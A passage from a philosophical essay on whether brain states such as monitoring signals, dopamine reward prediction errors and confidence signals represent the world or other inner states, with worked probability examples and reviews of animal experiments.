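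The example fails for two reasons. A strong F is still an F, so red objects cannot produce strong Fs 80% of the time if they produce Fs of any strength only 60% of the time. Also, both figures are probabilities of a state given red, while the backward condition requires the probability of red given a state. To calculate the second kind of probability from the first, we would need to know how common red objects are and how often each state occurs without them.

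The idea behind the example is sound, though, and it works with different numbers, which I have made up for illustration. Suppose red is present half the time. When red is present, the visual system produces a strong F 50% of the time, a weak F 30% of the time, and no F the rest of the time. When red is absent, the visual system produces a strong F 5% of the time and a weak F 35% of the time. M fires if and only if F is strong.

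Red is now present on 91% of the occasions when M fires, but on only 67% of the occasions when F occurs, so M is the better indicator of red, as Sebastián and Artiga wanted. Red is less likely to produce a strong F than to produce any F at all, but strong Fs are better evidence of red because they rarely occur without it.

The forward condition also favours red, as the table shows.

| Candidate for what M represents | How often it is present | Probability of M given it | Information M shares with it |
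|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | 0.50 | 0.21 bits |
| F of any strength | 60% | 0.46 | 0.25 bits |
| Strong F | 27.5% | 1.00 | 0.85 bits |

If red and F are the only candidates, M meets both conditions with respect to red, so the theory implies that M is about red things. Yet M shares more information with F than with red. M occurs with F on 27.5% of all occasions and with red on only 25%, but F is more common than red, so M accompanies a smaller proportion of Fs than of red things. The average also counts in F's favor the fact that M never fires without F, which the forward condition leaves out.

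The theorem does not settle the forward comparison in cases like this one, where F, treated as simply present or absent, does not screen off red from M. When F occurs, M fires 62.5% of the time if red is present and 12.5% of the time if it is absent, because red makes F more likely to be strong.

### How finely to divide the percept

The result changes if we allow *strong F* as a candidate. M is certain given a strong F, so no candidate could make M more probable. M is also a better indicator of strong Fs than F is. On Usher's conditions, M now represents a strong percept of red, which seems a sensible answer.

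So M is about the wall or about an inner state depending on whether we describe the percept as an F or as a strong F. Both descriptions are true of the same neurons. A researcher might record only whether the percept occurred, or she might record the neurons' firing rate. It would be odd if her choice changed what M is about, and she cannot make that choice from the probabilities alone.

Ryder's commentary contains an example that counts against always preferring the finer description. Someone's visual representation of squares is more likely to occur given a square in good light than given a square. If we always prefer the finer candidate, the representation means *square in good light* and could not be accurate about a square at dusk. Defenders of informational theories exclude such candidates. Usher allows objects as contents but not objects in particular situations. But *strong F* is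 related to *F* much as *square in good light* is related to *square*, so a general rule against fine-grained candidates would allow squares as contents but exclude the percept. One could make an exception for levels of neural activity, but correlation gives no reason to do so.

In the other arrangement, the deviant path described earlier, a stimulus D that tends to accompany red things can trigger M without the percept. This raises P(M | red) more than it raises P(M | F). Sebastián and Artiga stipulate that P(M | F) is still higher than P(M | D), so that M is not simply about D.

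They give no numbers, and fewer would work than one might expect. If D accompanied red things perfectly, P(M | D) would equal P(M | red), and so would also exceed P(M | F). But some numbers do work. Suppose that red is present half the time, that F occurs on 80% of occasions with red and 40% without, and that D occurs on all occasions with red and 30% without. Suppose also that F and D each trigger M half the time, independently of each other. Then the probability of M is 0.70 given red, 0.69 given F and 0.68 given D.

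Cao objects that this argument begs the question. She asks what independent reason there is to insist that M is about a percept if an external state predicts M best. Sebastián and Artiga reply by imagining that M is someone's belief that she is seeing something red. The theory they criticise implies that she could not have this belief in an environment where D accompanied red things closely enough, even though nothing in her would be different. If some higher-order theory of consciousness is true, she would also have no conscious experience of red there. It is hard to believe that a coincidence in her surroundings could have either effect. But Cao is right that this judgement needs a basis, which is presumably how the person goes on to use the belief.

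The deviant path also depends on which candidates we allow. With the numbers above, the probability of M is 0.75 when F and D occur together, which is higher than the 0.70 for red. Sebastián and Artiga cannot dismiss *F and D* for being a combination, because their argument about the moving ball also relies on one.

The wall affects M only through the states immediately before M in the chain, so P(M | O) is a weighted average of the probabilities of M given each complete configuration of those states. At least one configuration must therefore make M at least as probable as O does. If the theory allows every such configuration as a candidate, the wall can never rank strictly first in the forward comparison, and neither can the percept unless it is one of M's immediate causes.

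### Restricting the candidates

Most defences of informational theories restrict what can count as a state's content. Eliasmith excludes anything that an internal computation links to the state. This would rule out the colour and motion states as the content of F, so F could then be about the ball.

The restriction would also prevent M from being about F. According to one hypothesis, conscious experience of red requires a state in the prefrontal cortex that represents a percept of red. That may well be false, but Sebastián and Artiga think a definition of representation should not be enough to refute it. They add that, on some views, a process counts as a computation partly because of what its states represent. If so, we would have to know what those states represent before we could apply the restriction that is supposed to help determine it.

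Usher hints at a different restriction, which would limit contents to "objective world properties" rather than properties that depend on a subject. Sebastián and Artiga object that this would exclude other people's mental states along with one's own, and perhaps colours and money too. Rupert considers only the forward probabilities and allows only natural kinds as contents. He counts as a natural kind any kind that is useful to a successful science, provided that the science does not appeal to content. Types of neural state probably qualify, in which case the original problem returns. If they don't, his account implies that no state can represent them.

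One participant in the online discussion of the earlier version suggested a subtler restriction. Vision scientists posit "object files", which track an object and store information about its features. He argued that no earlier stage of vision represents objects, so there is no inner state for an object file to be about. Artiga replied that this assumes what the theory is meant to establish, because we can exclude the earlier feature states only if we already know that the file represents an object. The same reply applies to anyone who excludes the relay by saying that M is obviously about a percept.

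### Allowing several contents at once

Brian Skyrms avoids having to choose a single winner. On his theory, the informational content of a signal is a list of numbers, one for each possible state of affairs. For a state of affairs S and a signal M, the number is

log₂ [P(S | M) / P(S)].

The number is positive when the signal makes S more probable, negative when it makes S less probable, and minus infinity when it rules S out. In the illustration with strong and weak percepts, M's values are 0.86 for red, 0.74 for F, 1.86 for strong F, and −2.46 for the absence of red.

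Sebastián and Artiga ask whether the list should include mental states. If it should not, M cannot be about F. If it should, they expect both M and F to have positive numbers for inner and outer states, with nothing in the lists to mark either one as a monitoring state. Cao sees no problem here, because she thinks a signal that changes the probability of both a wall and a percept can carry information about both, and that a theory that treats them alike is pleasingly general.

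Cao's reply is reasonable if we only want to know what information M carries. *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* defends a related notion as a theory of natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire, and nothing said here counts against that. But the formula is symmetrical, so F has the same number in M's list as M has in F's, 0.74. The lists alone cannot show which state is monitoring the other. Adding that F causes M would break the symmetry, but the relay causes M too. And if M is about both the wall and the percept, we cannot say whether it is accurate when a person hallucinates red.

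### Adding a function

Sebastián and Artiga are more hopeful about functions. Perhaps selection shaped parts of the prefrontal cortex to indicate inner states and early visual areas to indicate things in the world. But they worry that the problem will return in a new form, because we can still ask why M has the function of carrying information about the percept and not about the wall. A sufficiently detailed account of functions might answer this, but correlation might then add little to the explanation of what M is about.

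Cao thinks that would be no loss, since researchers could still use correlations as evidence of functions. Usher disagrees with both sides. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, he discusses Ryder's model of how the cortex comes to detect the sources of correlated properties. He argues that the model can explain misrepresentation without functions, and that a statistical theory based on how well a system categorises things is closer to what neuroscientists do.

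The worry that the problem returns is fair, but the two kinds of theory still differ. Imagine two animals that share every probability in the illustration. In one, M makes the animal reach for fruit. In the other, M makes the animal store the percept in memory, which is useful because strong percepts are usually reliable. An informational theory has to give M the same content in both. In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga follows Millikan in tying content to what explained the consumer's past success. Such a theory can treat the two animals differently. It is less certain that it would make M in the second animal about the percept, since a stored percept is presumably useful because it is right about fruit.

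### Whether this is more than the distality problem

Sebastián and Artiga claim that errors in both directions are a more general problem than the classical distality problem. Whether they are depends on how one defines the classical problem. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, consider a chain with a distal cause, a middle link and a proximate cause, and require a theory to be able to select the middle link over *both* of the others. On that definition, assigning a content that is too far away is one of the two ways a theory can fail.

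Their test is lenient because a theory passes if it selects the middle link under at least one assignment of probabilities consistent with the chain. They apply it to theories that use only probabilities and causes. They also test whether a theory can solve the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state that dogs and distant foxes both trigger means *dog* and not *dog or distant fox*. Of the eight basic theories and 240 combinations they examine, some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both.

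One of the eight has the same form as Usher's forward condition. It fails on distality because, on Roche and Sober's assumption that the proximate cause screens off everything before it, nothing further back can make the state more probable than the proximate cause does. The backward condition cannot fix this, because Usher's theory, as Sebastián and Artiga state it, requires both conditions. Later informational theories may do better on other problems. *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020) offers one as a solution to misrepresentation and disjunction, but solving those problems would not in itself put the content at the right distance.

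Sebastián and Artiga add an argument that an informational theory can also assign M a content that is too distant. The argument succeeds only against a theory that excludes strong percepts, combinations of inner states, and whatever else immediately causes M from the candidates for its content. If the theory includes them, it assigns a content that is too near. Both errors therefore arise because correlation ranks the candidates but does not determine what counts as one.

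Even so, the problem is harder for monitoring states than for percepts. With the frog's signal, a theorist can exclude everything inside the frog as a candidate for what the signal is about. No similar boundary works for a monitoring state, because the theorist has to rule out the relay but keep the percept as a candidate, although both are inside the head and the relay correlates better with M.

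## The dopamine error signal: is it about reward or about a prediction of reward?

Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in brief bursts that help an animal learn which cues and actions lead to reward. The size of a burst depends on both the reward and how much reward the animal had predicted. The brain then uses the burst to revise that prediction. This makes the signal a useful test for theories of monitoring states, because a theorist can appeal to how the brain uses it as well as to what it correlates with.

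### How the error is calculated

The usual model of these neurons is temporal-difference learning, which began in computer science, as Starkweather and Uchida explain in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*. The learner stores a value estimate V(s) for each situation s, which is the reward it expects from then on. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, which may be zero, it calculates an error:

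δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where the learning rate α sets how much one experience can change the estimate. De Font Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese, a reward of 1. If the sound had no value for the mouse beforehand, the error is 1, and from then on the mouse expects something good when it hears the sound.

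Suppose that no further reward will follow, so that γV(s′) is zero, and that α is 0.5.

| Reward received | Stored estimate | Error | Estimate after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

The first two rows have different rewards but the same error. A reward of 1 appears in three rows, with a different error each time. So the error tracks the relation between the reward and the estimate, not the size of either one.

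Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of juice about a second after a light or sound. Common Currencies' *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about the philosophical paper of the same name, describes the results. When juice arrived without the cue, the neurons fired more just afterwards. When the cue came first, they fired more at the cue and did not respond to the juice. When the cue came but the juice did not, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. This counts against the once popular idea that dopamine simply signals pleasure, since the expected juice was presumably still pleasant.

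The formula predicts all three results. Let the juice be worth 1 and γ be 0.9. The trained monkey's estimate is 1 once the cue has appeared and about 0 before that, because the monkey cannot tell when the cue will come. The error is then 0 + 0.9 − 0 = +0.9 at the cue, 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the expected juice, and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when the juice fails to arrive. The monkey has had no juice at the cue, so the positive error there comes entirely from a second stored estimate, the value of the situation it has just entered.

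The model may not cover everything dopamine neurons do. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman cite evidence that dopamine activity also encodes errors in sensory predictions unrelated to reward, and Kahnt and a colleague (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a review of studies of rats and humans. If they are right, the signal is not only about reward. But a sensory prediction error also depends on a prediction, so it is still an open question whether the signal is about something inside the animal.

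### Shea's argument

Shea (2012) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that reward prediction errors are metarepresentations, although metarepresentation is commonly seen as a particularly sophisticated achievement. There is good evidence that dolphins and some primates can represent some of their own psychological states, but researchers disagree about whether other animals can. Reward prediction errors occur in humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps insects.

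His test, offered as a sufficient condition, is that M is a metarepresentation if its accuracy condition, or the condition for carrying out what it directs, concerns the *content* of another representation. M does not pass just because it concerns a representation. Common Currencies illustrates the difference with a price tag. The remark that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is about a representation but not its content, whereas the remark that the price is lower than it was last week is about the tag's content.

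Shea applies the test to a simple learner. For each available action, it stores an estimate of the reward the action will deliver on average. It chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and uses the error to revise the estimate for the action it chose. He assigns the error two contents at once:

- The descriptive content is that the estimate differs from the current feedback, and by how much.
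- The directive content is an instruction to revise the estimate up or down in proportion.

Ruth Millikan calls representations with both descriptive and directive content "pushmi-pullyu" representations. A honeybee's dance, for example, means both that there is nectar at a certain place and that the other bees should fly there. Both contents of the dopamine error signal concern how much reward the estimate represents, so the signal passes Shea's test. These contents are also non-conceptual, so an animal can have the signal without having a concept of a prediction or a mind.

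This argument depends largely on the updating mechanism. Many inner states take another inner state as input without being about it, as the edge detector discussed earlier shows. The error signal takes the estimate as input too, but it also leads to a change in that estimate, and this change is useful only if the signal is suitably related to the estimate.

A kitchen scale shows why the second feature matters. The scale stores the weight of an empty bowl and subtracts it from the total, so the display depends on a stored estimate, as the dopamine error signal does. But we read the display as the weight of the flour in the bowl, and nobody uses it to correct the stored weight.

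### Whether the signal means only that things went better than before

A sceptic could give the signal a content that is wholly about the world, such as "this action brought more reward than it used to". This is hard to refute with correlations, because the stored estimate is a running average of past rewards, with recent ones weighted more heavily. While learning works properly, subtracting the estimate from a reward gives the same number as subtracting that average (apart from a fading trace of the learner's initial estimate). The error therefore correlates perfectly with a fact about the animal's history of rewards. Sebastián and Artiga deny that correlations can settle what a state represents, and here the correlations fit a content about the world and a content about an inner state equally well.

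The two candidates have different implications when something goes wrong. Suppose that an action now yields a reward of 0.6 and will continue to do so. The error is +0.4 in each row of the next table, and α is again 0.5. A relay carries the estimate to the place where the brain compares it with the reward.

| Situation | "This action paid more than it used to" | "The stored estimate is below the reward" | "The relayed value is below the reward" | Effect of the update |
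|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action used to pay 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | 0.2 becomes 0.4, which is better |
| The action always paid 0.6, but the estimate has decayed to 0.2 | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate | 0.2 becomes 0.4, which is better |
| The action always paid 0.6 and the estimate is 0.6, but the relay delivers 0.2 | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | 0.6 becomes 0.8, which is worse |

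The update improves the estimate in exactly the rows where "the stored estimate is below the reward" is accurate. A theory that ties content to successful use therefore has a reason to prefer this candidate and to reject the history of rewards as too distant and the relay as too near. Unlike correlation, this reason doesn't depend on how finely the theorist divides up the candidates.

One could object that accurate estimates are useful only because they lead to food, so the signal's content should be about food. Papineau's notion of a specific function, which he used to stop the frog's signal from meaning *reproduction enhancer*, seems to answer this. The updating mechanism's most immediate function is to improve the estimate, and it has done that even if a rival then takes the food. This reply would not work for a monitoring state that made an animal reach for fruit, because its immediate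 effect would be on the animal's behavior toward fruit. The argument is also weaker if the burst has other uses. If it also made the animal move faster, the success of that use might depend on the reward and not on the estimate.

The table is harder to apply when rewards are random. Suppose a lever pays 1 on half of all presses and nothing on the rest, and the estimate is 0.5, which is correct. The error is then +0.5 or −0.5 on every press. Common Currencies paraphrases the signal as meaning that the expectation was correct, too low or too high, but on that reading a signal that was working properly would be wrong every time. Shea's wording avoids this because the estimate does differ from the *current feedback* by 0.5.

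However, the update now makes a correct estimate worse, by moving it from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.02, it would move only to 0.51 or 0.49, and the estimate would stay close to 0.5 over many presses. So an accurate signal does not guarantee that a particular update will help. This seems tolerable, since selection presumably favoured the mechanism for how it performed over many trials. But Papineau's rule that content is whatever *ensures* success would have to be loosened to allow for updates that don't help.

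### Whether the signal only regulates

Shea devotes part of his paper to ways of deflating a metarepresentational reading, and he considers what Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers have written about metacognitive feelings, such as the feeling that one knows a name one cannot yet recall.

Proust thinks that humans and a few other species use such feelings to monitor and control their own thinking, without forming representations of the states they monitor. She calls this procedural metacognition and contrasts it with analytic metacognition, which uses concepts of mental states and is metarepresentational. In *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, she proposes that all feelings belong to a special non-conceptual mode of representation that serves to evaluate and to guide action. She has compared metacognitive feelings to traffic lights, which stop or redirect traffic without referring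 to anything. By analogy, a burst of dopamine might raise an estimate without being about that estimate.

Carruthers tries to use first-order states to explain behaviour that others attribute to metacognition. He also holds that people know their own thoughts by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret other people. In a discussion on The Brains Blog's *How does metacognition work*, Proust describes her own view as strongly incompatible with this theory of self-knowledge. A deflationary reading of the dopamine signal in the spirit of Carruthers would make it about the world, with a content like "this action brought more reward than it used to". One in the spirit of Proust would make it a means of control that doesn't refer to the estimate.

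If metarepresentation requires concepts of mental states, Proust is right that a dopamine signal falls short, and Shea does not claim otherwise. To that extent, they are using "metarepresentation" differently. Shea's later paper, *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, even gives procedural metacognition a role of its own, arguing that a procedural metacognitive feeling supplies a reasoner's sense that a conclusion follows from its premises. But Proust and Shea also disagree substantively about whether a signal without concepts can refer to another inner state at all.

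Unlike a red traffic light, the dopamine signal has to vary in size to do its job. Suppose a lever delivers one unit of reward on 30% of presses and nothing on the rest. Updating the estimate in proportion to the error brings it to about 0.3, the average reward. If the signal only moved the estimate up or down by a small fixed step, the downward steps would outnumber the upward ones and the estimate would sink towards zero. The size of the signal therefore has to vary with the gap between the reward and the estimate, which gives us a standard for calling a particular signal wrong.

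A sceptic can accept this and still decline to speak of representation, because the arithmetic explains why the estimate settles at 0.3. But the sceptic can also treat the estimate as just a quantity that rises and falls and influences choice. The argument would then count against representation in the whole system, and would give no special reason to accept that the estimate has content while denying that the error does.

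Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, argues for a middle position, on which error signals have content but are *evaluations*, which she distinguishes from representations. She is mainly concerned with predictive coding, a theory on which the brain saves effort by passing on only the difference between the input it predicted and the input it received. She makes several objections to Shea:

- True and false are too coarse for error signals, since a prediction that narrowly misses and one that misses wildly would both count as false.
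- The directive content is absent or optional, because a system may ignore a small error, or may respond by acting instead of revising the prediction.
- Error signals do not occur when a prediction is correct, although a system whose job was to represent predictions would have as much reason to signal that they were true.

These objections have less force against the dopamine signal than against predictive coding in general. The descriptive content that Shea attributes to the signal includes the size of the difference, so it distinguishes small errors from large ones. In his simple model, a revision always follows an error. Dopamine neurons also fire at a background rate, so an unchanged rate when the expected juice arrives can signal zero error, just as a thermometer can read zero degrees.

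Figdor's positive account is also closer to Shea's than it first appears. She says that an error signal misevaluates when the difference it encodes is not the actual difference, and that it is pessimistic if it exaggerates the difference and optimistic if it understates it. A pessimistic signal might make someone overcorrect a hand movement that was only slightly off target. Figdor's standard is hard to tell apart from an accuracy condition, and one of the two things being compared is a prediction inside the system. Figdor and Shea agree that the signal concerns that prediction, whether or not we call it a representation.

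### A stored number and what it stands for

Subtraction requires only numbers. The brain might compare the reward with a quantity that happens to be stored in a representation, without treating that quantity as representing anything. In the price tag example, the signal would then be more like the remark about the printer.

Shea's test requires more than this, and there is reason to think the signal meets it. Imagine two animals that store their estimates as firing rates on different scales, so that an expected reward of 1 corresponds to ten spikes a second in one and fifty in the other. If both expect 0.6 and receive 1, both need an error of +0.4. Their firing rates differ but their expected reward is the same, and the update works only if the error depends on the expected reward. To explain why the same error suits both animals, we have to mention what their estimates stand for. Each animal's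 wiring does convert spikes into the right units, but it is wired that way because of what the spikes stand for.

It is much less clear that the signal represents the estimate *as* a representation. Someone who thinks "my percept is probably wrong" can distinguish a bad percept from an odd-looking wall. The dopamine signal doesn't carry this kind of distinction, because an error of +0.5 is the same whether the estimate was too low or the lever happened to deliver a reward by chance. The learner handles the difference only by revising its estimates a little at a time. So the case supports the claim that a simple signal can be about another state's content, but gives little support to the stronger claim that the signal represents that state as something that can be right or wrong.

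### Prediction errors throughout the brain

According to predictive processing, a general theory of the brain that builds on predictive coding, signals like these occur at every level of perception and action. The brain contains a hierarchy of models. Each sends predictions to the model below, receives errors from it, adjusts to account for them, and passes any unexplained error to the model above. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, apply Millikan's theory to these predictions and errors. In their account, a prediction represents a state of affairs, and a prediction error represents the discrepancy between the prediction and that state of affairs. The lower model sends the error, and the higher model uses it to improve. The error is a metarepresentation because its content is that the prediction was off by a certain amount.

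Pain and Mann compare their proposal with Shea's and note two differences. Neuroscientists have found the signals Shea discusses, whereas the signals in a predictive hierarchy are hypothetical, and Pain and Mann think it is unsettled whether the brain contains such a hierarchy. Shea's learner is also much simpler, because it stores a single number for each action and has no model of what causes what. In a predictive hierarchy, the error concerns the prediction and not the model that produced it. This is sensible, since a false model can produce a true prediction. With that adjustment, they think Shea's argument applies to predictive systems, which they describe as multi-tasking versions of his learner.

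They are less consistent about how distant the content is when they discuss examples. They imagine someone who wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes on a chair for a sinister figure. They say that both the predictions and the errors represent the chair inaccurately, with the content that there is a sinister figure. That content is first-order and leaves out the discrepancy. Their general account is more plausible, because a model needs information about how far its prediction missed, and a second signal with the content *sinister figure* would not supply it.

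If error signals make the models accurate, the first-order representations might seem to depend on metarepresentations, when the dependence should run the other way. Pain and Mann reply that how a representation gets its content is separate from how it stays accurate. A model gets its content by sharing a structure with the world, and innate expectations might give it a rough version of that structure before it receives any error signals.

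They say that Shea's account faces the same worry, but their answer doesn't directly apply to his learner, because a single number has no structure to share with anything. The number could instead get its content from its role in choice. The learner prefers actions with higher numbers, and this preference works only if the numbers correspond to how much reward the actions deliver. That makes the number an estimate of reward whether or not an error signal ever revises it, so the error can be about the estimate without circularity.

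## Confidence signals: about the stimulus or about the state that represents it?

It is easier to say what the dopamine signal is about because it has one well-studied effect, the revision of a stored estimate. Confidence has many effects. Someone unsure which way a distant crowd is moving may look again, ask a friend, bet less on her answer or admit that she is unsure. Her brain presumably contains a signal that rises and falls with how sure she is. The signal could mean "the crowd is probably moving left", which is about the crowd. It could also mean "my percept is probably reliable" or "my decision is probably correct", which would be about her own percept or decision.

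### The same confidence from different causes

Suppose that dots on a screen drift left or right, and that a person's visual system responds with a number X. Over many trials, X averages +s for rightward motion and −s for leftward motion, where s is the strength of the motion. Internal noise scatters the values around these averages with a standard deviation of σ. If both directions are equally common and the system has the right values for s and σ, the probability that the dots are drifting right is

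P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2sX/σ²)).

The table gives this probability when X takes its average value for rightward motion.

| Motion | Internal noise | X | Probability of rightward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (s = 0.5) | Low (σ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Strong (s = 2) | High (σ = 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Weak (s = 0.5) | High (σ = 2) | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Strong (s = 2) | Low (σ = 0.5) | 2 | Above 0.99 |

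Weak motion with little noise produces the same confidence as strong motion with a lot of noise. A system with only the confidence value 0.88 could not work out whether a brighter screen or a rest would help more.

Checking whether the signal is accurate does not help much to settle what it is about, either. If the person chooses "right", her decision is correct if and only if the dots are drifting right, so "the dots are drifting right" and "my decision is correct" have the same probability. The probabilities differ if her finger slips and she presses "left", because the dots are still probably drifting right but the response she gave is probably wrong. "My percept is reliable" differs from both claims, since an unreliable percept can still lead to a correct guess.

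### One source of evidence or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare several models of how people calculate confidence. In the first-order model, a person bases both her choice and her confidence on X. She chooses "right" if X is above zero, and her confidence in that choice is the probability in the formula above, with s equal to 1. Her confidence can never fall below 0.5, because any X that favoured "left" would have made her choose "left". So she could never think she had probably just made a mistake, although people quickly notice many of their errors in simple laboratory tasks.

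In the second-order model, the choice depends on one internal variable, A, and confidence depends on another, C. Each averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion. Each has its own noise, and a correlation ρ links the two. The person calculates

P(right | C, choice) ∝ P(right | C) × P(choice | C, right),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". She does the same for "left" and scales the two results so that they add up to 1. The last term is the probability that she would have made this choice, given C, if the dots were drifting right. She has no direct access to A, so she averages over the values it could have had:

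P(choice | C, right) = ∫ P(choice | A) P(A | C, right) dA.

Suppose that both noise levels are 1, ρ is 0.6 and she has chosen "right".

| C | Confidence in "right" from C alone | Confidence in "right" from C and the choice |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

In the bottom row, she thinks she has probably made a mistake. In the middle row, C gives her no information about the dots, but her confidence is 0.69 because her choices are usually right. If the two noise levels are equal and ρ is 1, then A and C are the same variable, so the model reduces to the first-order one.

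The column for C alone shows that she could also detect errors without treating her choice as evidence. In what Fleming and Daw call a "postdecisional" model, she receives more evidence about the dots after choosing and adds it to what she already had. If X was 0.3 when she chose "right", her confidence was 0.65. If a further sample of −1.2 then arrives, the total is −0.9 and her confidence drops to 0.14, so she detects the error just from the additional information about the dots.

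Only the second-order model predicts that making a choice will itself affect confidence. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence separates right from wrong answers better when people rate it after choosing than before. Overall confidence is also lower after choosing, since people sometimes choose against C. The evidence supports the improvement better than the drop. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Ratings made after answering separated right from wrong answers better, but the drop in overall confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more experiments with the same improvement, and overall confidence fell in only one of them.

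Another difference is how well confidence can track accuracy. d′ measures how well a person's choices separate the two stimuli, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. If her confidence used only the evidence behind her choices, meta-d′ should not exceed d′. Fleming and Daw find that it often does in data from four earlier studies, although others have suggested that such values are artefacts of estimation. If the values are real, confidence draws on information that the choice did not use. That supports a separate confidence variable, but some of the extra information may come directly from the stimulus, which would make confidence less like a readout of the first-order state.

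### What the second-order model leaves open

Singh and colleagues use the term "second-order computation" for processing that represents something *about* a first-order state. In Fleming and Daw's model, "second-order" instead describes how the calculation works. The integral averages over all possible values of A, the first-order state in the causal chain, so A does not appear in the result, which is the probability that the dots are drifting right. To turn this into the probability that her decision is correct, the person only needs to know which decision she made.

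Fleming and Daw say that the calculation is equivalent to judging another person's performance. If you have a poor view of the screen and a friend with a better view says "right", you become more confident that the dots are drifting right. How much more depends on how good you think your friend's eyesight is. You make assumptions about your friend, but your conclusion can still be only about the dots. Someone who treats her own choice as evidence could likewise reach a conclusion about the dots.

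The calculation includes a distribution over A, P(A | C, right), and a state that encoded this distribution would be a good candidate for being about A. But a brain could also learn which level of confidence goes with each combination of C and choice, as in the table above, with no intermediate step that corresponds to A. Fleming and Daw describe what a system should calculate and leave open how the brain does it.

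They also leave open why A and C are correlated. C could be a noisy readout of A, which would make it a relay. Or C could come from the stimulus by a parallel pathway, in which case A might have no effect on it. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* reports EEG activity that tracks errors in the evidence for confidence better than errors in the evidence for the decision. This suggests that the brain has something like C, but it fits either explanation of the correlation.

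### Animals that decline a test

Animals cannot tell an experimenter how sure they are, so experimenters let them avoid a test. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes an experiment in which J. David Smith and his colleagues showed two rhesus monkeys a series of images and then a single image. The monkeys could respond that the single image had been in the series, that it had not, or that they did not know.

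An animal might learn to decline whatever looks difficult, without monitoring anything. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) had monkeys pick out a picture they had seen earlier, after delays of different lengths. On some trials, they could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys' accuracy fell as the delay grew, and they declined tests after long delays. But when they could have declined and took the test anyway, they still did well after long delays. A rule of declining after any long delay cannot explain this. The monkeys must have been sensitive to something that varied between trials with the same delay, and the most natural candidate is how well they remembered the picture.

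*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports a similar result in vision. Two monkeys judged which way dots were moving, and on a random half of trials they could choose a "sure bet", a smaller but guaranteed reward. They were more accurate when they had turned down the sure bet than when it was not available. According to the paper, this is evidence that the monkeys' confidence was a prediction of accuracy based on the state of an inner decision variable on that trial, not an estimate of how hard the trial was.

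This shows that the behaviour depended on an inner state, but the first-order model makes the same prediction. Suppose s and σ are both 1. A monkey that always answers is right 84% of the time. If it takes the sure bet whenever X is between −0.5 and 0.5, it does so on 24% of trials and is right on 91% of the rest. This only requires X to affect what the monkey does, and the monkey doesn't need to represent X.

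In 2008, Peter Carruthers proposed first-order reinterpretations of the animal experiments. On this kind of interpretation, a monkey that declines has a weak representation that the dots are drifting right, and so it prefers the guaranteed reward. It doesn't also represent that its representation is weak. The memory experiment can be interpreted the same way, because the monkey might have only a weak representation that a certain picture appeared earlier, which would be about a past event and not about its memory of the event.

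In other experiments, subjects placed bets after answering. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes one by Kornell, Son and Terrace, in which monkeys picked the one picture out of nine that had appeared in an earlier set of six. They then chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon produced a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error, while the low-confidence icon always produced a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors. A wish to avoid the test can't explain this result, but a judgment about the picture, that it was probably in the set, would be enough to explain a high bet.

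Templer and Hampton (2011) report in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* that monkeys' responses to weak memories generalised across several tests. This makes it less likely that the monkeys had learned to respond to one external cue, much as Dretske's requirement of many routes was meant to exclude proximal contents. But the result is also compatible with Carruthers's kind of explanation, which doesn't require monitoring, since weak first-order representations could themselves affect behaviour in many tests.

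Monkeys' confidence also departs from their accuracy in systematic ways. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, reproduce several of these departures with a single Bayesian model of how monkeys infer the hidden state of the world. Errors in confidence are therefore not good evidence for a separate monitor that makes its own mistakes, or for the view that confidence is about an inner state.

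### Rats that wait for a reward

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, looked for confidence in the activity of individual neurons. Rats had to indicate which of two mixed odours was stronger, which was harder when the mixture was nearly equal (Medical Xpress, 2008). Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired at rates that closely matched what models of confidence predicted. When rewards were delayed, rats were more willing to wait if the model predicted higher confidence.

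Models of confidence predict that it will rise with the strength of the stimulus after correct choices and fall after errors. This may sound as if the rat has to know when it has made an error. Fleming and Daw show that it doesn't, because the first-order model predicts the same pattern. If σ is 1 and confidence depends on how far X is from zero, the average distances are:

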